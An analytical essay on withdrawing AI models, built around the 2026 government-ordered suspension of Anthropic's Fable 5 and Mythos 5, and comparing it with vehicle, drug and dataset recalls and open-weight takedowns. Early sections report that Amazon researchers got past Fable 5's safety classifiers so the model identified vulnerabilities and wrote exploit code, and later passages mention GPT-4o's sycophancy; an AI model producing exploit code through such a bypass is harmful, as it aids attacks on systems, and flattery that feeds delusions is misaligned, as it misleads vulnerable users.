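In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had to comply before arguing, and it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Outsiders recorded the times, so this is a rare case in which the delay in shutting down a large hosted model can be measured in minutes.

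### Three days on sale

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic released both on 9 June.

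Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Claude, then found a way to get past Fable 5's classifiers. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, after which the Trump administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or take the models off the market.

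Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1pm call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The company hadn't complied when the formal order arrived.

| Eastern time, 12 June | What happened |
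|---|---|
| 1:00pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, according to its source |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50pm | Its status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01pm | At least one user can still reach Fable 5 |
| 9:26pm | Amazon's cloud service, AWS, announces that it is revoking access in all regions |
| 9:59pm | A script that keeps calling the model finds it cut off |
| 10:25pm | APIYI, a company that resells access through AWS, announces a pause |

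IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserve the status notices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the two observations from users.

The observed cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. Anthropic probably spent part of that time reading the letter and deciding how to comply, so the technical work may have been quicker. The script tested only one route to the model, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Even so, the execution delay was a few hours for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

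Several conditions favoured a quick shutdown. Anthropic faced the threat of criminal penalties, few customers can have rebuilt their products around a three-day-old model, and the company's older models kept running. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years might take longer, mostly because the company would hesitate first.

### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans too

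The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A company can usually block a country by checking where requests come from, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, but a network address doesn't show a user's citizenship. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

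If the order had given a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have responded more narrowly, perhaps by asking business customers to certify their staff's nationality. Offering a public chatbot, though, would have meant checking the passports of millions of people. According to the law firm Steptoe, the strange part of the episode was that an export rule determined who lost the model, regardless of the suspected danger or the model's usefulness to particular customers.

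Officials may not have minded. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the models altogether.

### The reason for the order

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry was that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would expose the underlying model's hacking abilities. One official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

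Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* objected that the evidence was thin. The government had described only one bypass, and only verbally. The bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Nobody had shown the company a worrying bypass that had "led to a harmful result". Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

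Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute with a regulator, but others can easily check the claim. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

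The government still had some reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon in every press release.

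Officials acted on a suspected risk, and no victim, complaint or damage came before the order. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. Because no harm preceded the order, it is no evidence that harm leads to withdrawal. GPT-4o stayed on sale for almost six months after Adam Raine's parents sued, and nothing about the Fable 5 episode suggests that a developer would now withdraw a model sooner in a similar case.

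### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Lutnick's letter, which covered every foreigner in the world, had no precedent.

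Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

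Both grounds are open to challenge because Anthropic had not sent the model anywhere. Customers abroad typed requests and received answers, while the weights stayed on machines the company controlled. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

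Orders to withdraw a model are less reliable when their legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and negotiated, but a company with less to lose, or a foreign one, might have gone to court and kept the model running.

### How the models came back

The order set no public conditions for lifting it. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and remained unrestricted. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

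Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This vetted group could again use the model with fewer safeguards, while the public version stayed off. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

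The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July. It had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the conditions in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models before release.

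Fable 5's withdrawal and return resemble those of the drug natalizumab, which came back to the market with new safeguards. Whether the public was safer during the 18 days without Fable 5 depends on whether Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things. If it is, people could still buy the same abilities from Anthropic and its competitors.

### What the shutdown cost customers

When Mythos was shut down, companies lost a tool their security teams had been using to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s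 Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week earlier, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no supplier should be able to cut the United States off from an AI system its missions depend on.

The most detailed complaint came from Legion, an American company that makes litigation software and employs its developers in Canada. It sued the Commerce Department on 23 June. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) quotes Legion's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to emphasize the harm, and it had operated without Fable 5 until 9 June. Its better argument was that rivals might pull ahead during a suspension of unknown length, though most of them had lost the model too.

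The shutdown hurt Anthropic too. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that similar orders could recur and damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Neither the company nor its customers have published a total for the losses, so it is hard to tell how much harm a shutdown would need to prevent to be worthwhile.

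### What switching off a hosted model involves

A developer first switches a model off in its own services. For Anthropic, these were the Claude website and app, the API, and two tools for coding and office work (The Next Web, 2026). The developer can leave the weights in place and only has to make its servers refuse any request that names the model.

Work in progress is harder to handle. Feedbagel's *Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 access following US government directive* summarises a notice to developers that new sessions would run on another model while existing Fable 5 sessions would return errors. An AI agent halfway through a long task stopped. This is a nuisance with a chatbot, but an agent that is moving money or changing a database could leave the job half done. A careful shutdown would let such tasks reach a safe stopping point, unless the task itself is the danger.

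The cloud companies AWS, Google and Microsoft also sold Fable 5. AWS offered it through its own Bedrock service and through a version of Anthropic's platform (AWS, 2026). Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access, and the AWS notice appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's own. Anthropic's services reopened on 1 July, and the cloud versions were to follow as quickly as possible.

Beyond the cloud providers, other companies resell access to models or build it into their products. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot, on the day of the order. APIYI (2026) stopped supplying the model because AWS had. Its customers' programs tried the model three times and then received an error message from Amazon's software. A reseller without the weights has nothing to sell once its supplier cuts off access, so a withdrawal reaches this part of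 the chain automatically.

If a cloud company held a model's weights and could keep answering requests against the developer's wishes, switching the model off would depend on the developer's contract and on the cloud company's willingness to lose the income.

Suppose a developer answers 60 per cent of a model's requests itself and cloud companies answer the rest. The developer stops its service one hour after the decision to withdraw the model, and the cloud companies stop theirs four hours after the decision. For the three hours in between, the withdrawal is 60 per cent complete. After the decision, the model still answers as many requests as it normally would in 2.2 hours (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), nearly three-quarters of them through the cloud companies.

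### Applications tied to one version

Many applications call a model by the exact name of one version. Instructions tuned for that version may work badly with the next, and businesses that have tested one version don't want it replaced without warning. When the provider withdraws the version, the application fails until someone changes the name or the application switches to a fallback automatically.

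Planned retirements give users time to switch to another model. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July 2026 that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, and suggested a replacement for each. An emergency withdrawal gives no such notice, so users need to have a fallback in place already. Steptoe advised its clients not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

A fallback model can cause the same harm as the model it replaces. Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for Fable 5, and according to Anthropic it could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone withdrawing a model for encouraging delusions would need to know that the replacement doesn't encourage them too. An older model is often the easiest substitute, but the fault may predate the version that drew attention to it, as GPT-4o's long-standing sycophancy shows.

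Even routine retirements tend to leave a model available for some uses. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced that GPT-5.2 would be removed from most of Copilot but would remain for code review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed available to individual subscribers on annual plans after the September cutoff. These exceptions are harmless when a model is merely old, but when it is withdrawn for harm, the harm can continue through each of them. The developer needs a list of the exceptions before it can claim that the withdrawal is complete.

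### How complete recalls of other products are

As a fraction, recall completeness is

*C* = units removed or repaired / units in use when the recall begins.

Two US agencies collect roughly comparable figures for recalled products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired each year. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published its figures for household goods at a 2017 recall workshop. The market researcher J.D. Power compared newer and older cars in 2016.

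| Recalled products in the United States | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, NHTSA average | About 75% |
| Cars of model years 2013–2017 | 73% |
| Cars of model years 2003–2007 | 44% |
| Consumer products, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Consumer products already with buyers | 6% |
| Consumer products whose buyers receive a direct notice | About 50% |

The 65 and 6 per cent figures differ because they use different denominators. Suppose a company has made 100,000 faulty heaters, and 60,000 are still in warehouses and shops. It retrieves all of those and 6 per cent of the 40,000 in people's homes. It can report that it has corrected 62 per cent of the heaters, but 37,600 are still in people's homes, where they could start a fire.

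Cars have higher correction rates mainly because states register them, so a manufacturer can write to the current owner even if the car has been resold. Few people register products such as toasters, but where a seller has buyers' contact details and uses them, the correction rate rises to about half.

Price and age also affect whether owners respond to a recall. An owner will take a $30,000 car to a dealer for a free repair but may not post back a $15 toy for a refund. Older cars have often changed hands several times, and their owners are less likely to use a dealer or expect to keep the car for long. A shortage of parts can also delay repairs, as it did for many owners after the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal at drivers. If the manufacturer can correct a software fault over the air, the owner doesn't have to make the trip.

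Medicines have no equivalent national rate, because pharmacies can return their stock but nobody counts the tablets patients have at home. Researchers have, however, measured the effect of warnings, a milder measure than withdrawal. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, studied the reflux drug after the FDA told doctors in 1998 not to give it to patients with certain illnesses or other prescriptions. In the year before the warning, 26, 30 and 60 per cent of users at three sites had one of these illnesses or prescriptions. In the year after, 24, 28 and 58 per cent did. The warning had reached doctors but changed prescribing very little. The manufacturer stopped marketing the drug in 2000.

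With implanted devices, it can be right for a recall to leave many units in place. When Medtronic recalled a defibrillator wire in 2007, about 268,000 patients worldwide had received one. Doctors were advised against routinely removing working wires, because the operation was itself dangerous.

A hosted model has every advantage on this list. The operator knows its customers, and the repair costs them nothing and takes effect whether or not they respond. A withdrawal can therefore be almost 100 per cent complete within hours, as it apparently was with Fable 5.

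### Open-weight models after a takedown

Open-weight models have almost none of these advantages. The developer doesn't know who has copies, the holders gain nothing by deleting them, and a file that works today will still work in ten years. Unlike a recalled car, a model can also be copied thousands of times by anyone who has it, so more copies may be in use a month after the takedown than on the day itself. Three cases show how this happens.

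A team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024 and removed it about a day later. No one had reported any harm, but the researchers said they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the files and reposted them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and commercial services later offered the largest version to paying customers. The models' Apache 2.0 licence grants perpetual, irrevocable rights, so this was lawful.

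Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had much longer to spread. The company Runway released it in October 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links that the model's training data came from, included links to child sexual abuse material. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason.

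By then hobbyists had trained thousands of variants, many of them for pornography. Volunteers posted a copy of the original on the same site under a nearly identical name. The most visible effect of the takedown was that software that automatically fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, which users could fix in a few minutes by entering the new address.

VibeVoice is the closest of the three to a withdrawal after misuse. In August 2025 Microsoft released this speech generator, which can imitate a person's voice. In early September it disabled the project's code page, saying people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose. It later reopened the page without the code for generating speech. The original licence allowed copying, and volunteers kept the code and the largest model in circulation.

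| Model | Time on official release | Reason given | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | About a day | A missed safety test | Reposted files and commercial services |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 22 months | None | A mirror and thousands of variants |
| VibeVoice | Under two weeks | Use outside its stated purpose | Copies of the code and weights |

Microsoft acted within a day, but that did not help it recover WizardLM-2. Withdrawing a popular model may be useful only within hours of its release, and the developer would have to discover the harm in that time too. Neither Microsoft nor Runway could calculate *C*, because neither knew how many copies existed. Their takedowns had no direct effect on copies already downloaded.

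A takedown still does some good. It ends the developer's endorsement, and casual users who would have downloaded the model from its official page may choose another. It can also do harm by removing that page, which usually carries warnings about the model's faults and a place to report new ones. Volunteers who repost the weights may not copy the warnings, provide a way to report faults, or fix security flaws.

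### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail with training data. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two collections had withdrawn them in 2019. Microsoft had gathered MS-Celeb-1M from photographs on the web, and Duke University had filmed pedestrians on its campus for DukeMTMC. Both drew criticism because the people in them had not agreed to appear and because the images could help build surveillance systems.

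Researchers went on using both datasets after they were withdrawn. Copies remained on file-sharing sites, and other teams had built cleaned-up or relabelled versions that stayed online under their own names. Someone who downloaded one of these versions might not have known that the original had been withdrawn. Models trained on the data also stayed in circulation, and deleting the photographs does not change a face recognition model that has already been trained on them.

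Peng and colleagues also blame the way the creators withdrew the data. When a web page is simply removed, people who hold copies don't learn why it has gone or whether they should stop using the data. A scientist could reasonably have assumed that the link was broken. The study covers only academic papers, where researchers name their data, so it misses companies that used the collections without saying so. Later use was probably more widespread than the study found.

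Most people who use an open-weight model use a derivative, such as a compressed copy that fits on a laptop or a version fine-tuned for a particular job. A recall notice that names only the original will miss these users.

### Ways to reach more copies

One remedy is to write the power of recall into the licence, as was done for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its licence reserves a right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks its terms, and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the model file contains no mechanism for doing this remotely, and there is no sign that Runway relied on the clause when it removed the model. Such terms can influence a large company with lawyers but do little about an anonymous user, as the alleged military use of Meta's models suggests.

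Copyright claims have a similar reach. After users leaked LLaMA in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites, and GitHub removed a program for downloading the weights, but the model kept spreading through file-sharing networks.

A registry of copies and derivatives would address the problem that Peng and colleagues found. Hugging Face has a partial one. Uploaders can identify the model they built theirs from, and the site displays the resulting family tree. After a withdrawal, the site could use the tree to warn the owners of every listed descendant, or remove those models. But listing is voluntary, and the tree omits private copies and anything posted elsewhere. The site could also block files whose digital fingerprint matches the withdrawn model's, but changing a single number in the weights produces a new fingerprint, and ordinary compression changes nearly all the numbers.

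Developers can also register the people who download a model, as Meta has done by asking for contact details before users download its Llama models. The developer could then notify those users directly. For household goods, direct notice is associated with a correction rate of about half, but that figure would be optimistic for a model, because a person using a voice generator for fraud has a strong reason to keep it, unlike the owner of a faulty heater. Registration is more promising for faults that hurt the user, such as a security flaw or bad medical answers, because the user then wants the repair.

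The organisation behind LAION-5B took the dataset down in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, along with a way for others to remove the same links from their own copies. This relied on researchers' self-interest, since those who did not want to possess illegal material had good reason to switch. The cleaned version could not change models that people had already trained on the old one.

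Governments could focus on companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. These companies have addresses, bank accounts and logs, and people without powerful computers depend on them to use the largest models. A requirement to stop serving withdrawn models would have applied to the businesses that sold access to WizardLM-2, but not to a person running the smaller version at home. No country is known to have imposed such a requirement. It would need an agreed authority to declare a model withdrawn, because the developer has no right to take back a model released under Apache 2.0.

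## How much harm withdrawal can prevent

Suppose a flawed model starts causing harm on the day of its release and does *h* of harm every day. If nobody withdraws it, it stays in use for *L* days and does *hL* of harm in total. Let *D* be the sum of the detection, decision and execution delays, and *c* the share of use that the withdrawal ends. The harm continues in full until day *D*. Over the remaining *L* − *D* days, withdrawal prevents *ch* of harm a day. Dividing the harm prevented by the total gives the share prevented:

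*ch*(*L* − *D*) / *hL* = *c*(1 − *D*/*L*)

This holds when *D* is less than *L*. If the delay is longer, the developer retires the model before anyone would have withdrawn it, so withdrawal prevents no harm.

Developers' retirement lists give realistic values for *L*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* includes 11 Claude models with a date in their names that were retired 365 to 774 days after that date, with a median of 427. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026, after about 490 days. It plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o a month later, after about 890 days. Developers can remove a model from a consumer product much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after the date in its name, but will keep it in the API until April 2027.

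### Four illustrations

The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The visible flaw resembles the sycophantic update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, and the six-year delay is the median time from first report to withdrawal for medicines.

| Illustration | *D* | *L* | *c* | Harm prevented | Most useful improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaw in a hosted model | 4 days | 180 days | 1 | 98% | Little left to gain |
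| Slow harm from a hosted model | 270 days | 540 days | 1 | 50% | Faster detection |
| Hosted model with a medicine-like delay | 6 years | 540 days | 1 | 0% | Cutting the delay by more than three-quarters |
| Open-weight model | 30 days | 540 days | 0.3 | 28% | Reaching more copies |

For the slow harm, each day saved in detection, decision or shutdown raises the share of harm prevented by about 0.2 percentage points. But there are far more days to save in detection. If the 270 days consist of 240 to notice the harm, 28 to decide and two to switch the model off, an instant shutdown would raise the share prevented from 50 to 50.4 per cent, while halving the detection delay would raise it to 72 per cent.

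Even halving the medicine-like delay from six years to three would prevent no harm. None of the 11 Claude models lasted three years, so a model would reach its scheduled retirement before it could be withdrawn.

For the open-weight model, an immediate takedown would prevent 30 per cent of the harm instead of 28. Doubling *c*, the share of use that the takedown ends, would prevent 57 per cent. Nobody has measured *c* for an open-weight model, and 0.3 may be too high, given that recalls correct only 6 per cent of the consumer products that US buyers already have.

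GPT-4o, a rough real example, left ChatGPT 21 months after its launch. By the formula, withdrawing it in month 13, when the New York Times reported on users' delusions, would have prevented 38 per cent of the harm, and withdrawing it in month 15, when Adam Raine's parents sued, would have prevented 29 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was used less in its last months. From August 2025, only subscribers who selected it could use it.

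Retiring a harmful model through the ordinary process would lose much of the benefit of withdrawal. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI gives at least six months for most models in its API. In the slow-harm case, a further 60 days' delay cuts the share of harm prevented from 50 to 39 per cent, and a further 180 days cuts it to 17 per cent. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons.

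### Growing use and spreading copies

Few models have constant use. If use grows steadily from zero, the harm done by day *D* is (*D*/*L*)² of the total. Withdrawing the slow-harm model halfway through its life then prevents 75 per cent of the harm, instead of the 50 per cent prevented under constant use. If use starts high and declines steadily to zero, the same withdrawal prevents 25 per cent.

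When a model's use is growing, withdrawal prevents a larger percentage of the total harm, but each day of delay also causes more harm than the last. If use doubles every 90 days, withdrawing a model on day 360 instead of day 270 more than doubles the harm it causes before withdrawal.

The formula also treats *c* as fixed, but copies of an open-weight model spread while the developer decides what to do. Suppose the share of use that a takedown can end starts at 100 per cent and halves every 15 days. A takedown after 30 days then prevents 24 per cent of the harm, one after 15 days prevents 49 per cent, and one after two days prevents 91 per cent. Copies could spread faster than this, since users had already copied WizardLM-2 when Microsoft removed it after about a day.

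### Users who move to another model

People who lose a model may find a way back to it or switch to another. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) also found a rise in Italian users of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where a user is. These figures do not show how many people got back into ChatGPT. These tools would not get around a worldwide shutdown, because the model would not be available in any country.

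Switching to a competitor is a problem even when the shutdown is worldwide. If a share *s* of the withdrawn use moves to a model that does *r* times as much harm, the share of harm prevented becomes

*c*(1 − *D*/*L*)(1 − *sr*).

If everyone who used the model with the visible flaw switches to one that is 80 per cent as harmful, withdrawal prevents about 20 per cent of the harm instead of 98 per cent. If the replacement is more harmful than the original, withdrawal increases the harm. For the Fable 5 shutdown, *r* would have been close to 1 if Anthropic was right that older models could find the same vulnerabilities.

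The most attached users may be the most likely to look for something similar. Before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, PC Gamer reported that some people with AI partners were looking to move them elsewhere. One user said in a video that the model had given them access to parts of their brain that nothing else had. If such users are also most at risk of delusion or dependence, an average value of *s* will overstate how much harm the withdrawal prevents.

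### Successors with the same flaw

Developers direct users of a retired model to a replacement, usually one of their own. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 to users of Opus 4.1, for example, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to users of GPT-5. If the replacement has the same flaw, the harm continues after the withdrawal.

Suppose four successive models share a flaw, each is in use for 540 days, and the developer discovers the flaw on day 270 of the first model's use. Withdrawing only that model, and using a harmless older one until the successor's planned launch, prevents 270 of the 2,160 days of harm, or 12.5 per cent. If the developer instead launches the flawed successor early, the withdrawal prevents no harm. Finding the cause and removing it from all four models prevents 87.5 per cent.

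Inheritance also changes the medicine-like case. A flaw that took six years to act on could outlast four models, so retiring each one would give no protection. The developer would need to keep complaints about old models and check them against new ones, because complaints too few to establish a signal for any one model might be enough to establish one for the whole line.

Fine-tuned models can inherit flaws from the model they are based on. Under OpenAI's policy, they shut down on the same schedule as that model, so a withdrawal that followed this policy would remove them too.

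### The cost of a false alarm

Withdrawing a harmless model deprives people of something useful. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ChatGPT block. The loss for those cut off may have been larger, because the estimate includes people who got round the block. The loss may also have been brief, because the effects estimated in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) were fading by the time its study period ended on 7 April, about a week into the block.

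How much evidence should be required before withdrawing a model depends on how its possible damage compares with its benefit. Suppose a model provides one unit of benefit a day but, if it is harmful, also does four units of damage. Once the chance that it is harmful exceeds 25 per cent, keeping it in use does more harm than good on average. Waiting for near certainty would therefore be a mistake, even though most withdrawals at the 25 per cent mark would turn out to be false alarms.

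More sensitive monitoring can also be worthwhile even if it causes many false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 has such a flaw, and better monitoring cuts the total delay from 270 days to 90. At three units of net damage a day, this prevents 540 units of damage per flawed model, or 27 per model released. A false alarm that takes a harmless model offline for 18 days, as long as Fable 5 was, loses 18 units of benefit. Better monitoring therefore does more good than harm if it adds fewer than 1.5 false alarms per model released. This estimate leaves out the harm from broken products and the tendency of staff to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

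### Rare disasters

The formula suits harm that builds up gradually, such as bad medical advice given to many people. A disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, either happens before the withdrawal or doesn't. If disasters strike at random at an average rate *λ*, the chance of at least one before the withdrawal is

1 − *e*^(−*λD*).

If one disaster is expected per 1,000 days of use, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.4 per cent during a four-day delay in withdrawal and 24 per cent during a 270-day delay. If the model stayed in use for its full 540 days, the chance would be 42 per cent.

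These figures assume that something other than a disaster, such as a near miss or a researcher's warning, prompts the withdrawal. If a disaster is the first signal, withdrawal can prevent only later ones, and the chance of at least one over the 540 days stays at 42 per cent however quickly the developer reacts. Withdrawing the model immediately after the first disaster would reduce the expected number from 0.54 to 0.42, or by 23 per cent. For a disaster expected once in 10,000 days, the reduction would be about 3 per cent, because a second one within the 540 days is unlikely anyway. Withdrawal after a disaster is therefore least useful against the rarest kinds, which may also be the worst.

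Acemoglu and Lensman's model of technology adoption includes a disaster that arrives at random. Each sector that has already adopted the technology then has some chance of being unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The expected loss from adopting early is proportional to the chance of being stuck, so it would be zero if every sector could always switch back. That result depends on the assumption that society recognises the disaster and acts on it immediately. With a delay of months, even a fully reversible technology could do serious damage.

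They also found that society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster and a disaster would do great damage, because in their model the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Similarly, if AI models become more capable with each release, a delay in withdrawal that was tolerable for one model may be too long for its successor.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Late detection can also make a withdrawal harder to carry out. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but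 nobody could foresee the air pollution. When later generations could see it, too much else already depended on cars.

A longer detection delay may lengthen the decision delay and reduce *c*, because in the meantime businesses build products on the model, users become attached to it, and copies spread.

The retirement lists suggest that individual AI models are less entrenched than cars. Developers regularly remove models that customers depend on, and the customers move to a newer one. Customers seem to depend mostly on having some capable model, often from the same company. Developers can therefore withdraw one bad version fairly easily when a good replacement exists, but withdrawing a whole line of models that shared a flaw would be much harder.

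Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also recommended keeping several technical options available so that society does not rely on any one of them. For an AI customer, this could mean keeping a second model from another developer ready. Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody can predict a technology's harms at all, nobody can tell whether the ability to correct mistakes is worth paying for.

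### What it is worth to keep the option

Economists can estimate the value of this flexibility, though doing so requires the kind of rough prediction that Croy thought necessary. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped develop the idea, now called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but if the government leaves it for now, it can learn what the forest is worth and then decide. The quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of two immediate commitments, clearing the forest now or preserving it for good.

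A developer that is considering whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice. Suppose a safe model brings society 10 units of benefit a year as an open-weight model and 8 as a hosted one. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it does 40 units of net damage a year in either form. Over two years, publishing immediately has an expected value of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10.

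The developer could instead host the model for a year and publish the weights only if it proves safe. If a year of use is certain to expose any danger, the expected value is

(0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40) + 0.9 × 10 = 12.2.

Hosting the model permanently, whatever the developer learned, would be worth only 6.4 units, less than the 10 from publishing immediately, so the option value is 12.2 − 10 = 2.2 units. But if the danger stays hidden throughout the first year, the developer publishes the weights anyway. Hosting first is then worth only 8.2 units, less than publishing immediately, because society has given up some benefit and learned nothing. On these numbers, hosting first is better only if a year of use has at least a 45 per cent chance of exposing the danger. The OECD makes the same point about forests, where delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

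Imperfect withdrawal also weakens Gans's argument for early release. His model assumed that a signal of harm ended all further use. With damage four times the benefit, full adoption was then worthwhile up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. If half the use continued after the signal, that limit would fall to about 30 per cent.

A developer or regulator could limit how fast use grows instead of relying on withdrawal alone. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a cap on growth that a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns about the risks or how far its interests differ from society's. Their model assumes that a company can never scale back, which fits an open-weight release better than a hosted one.

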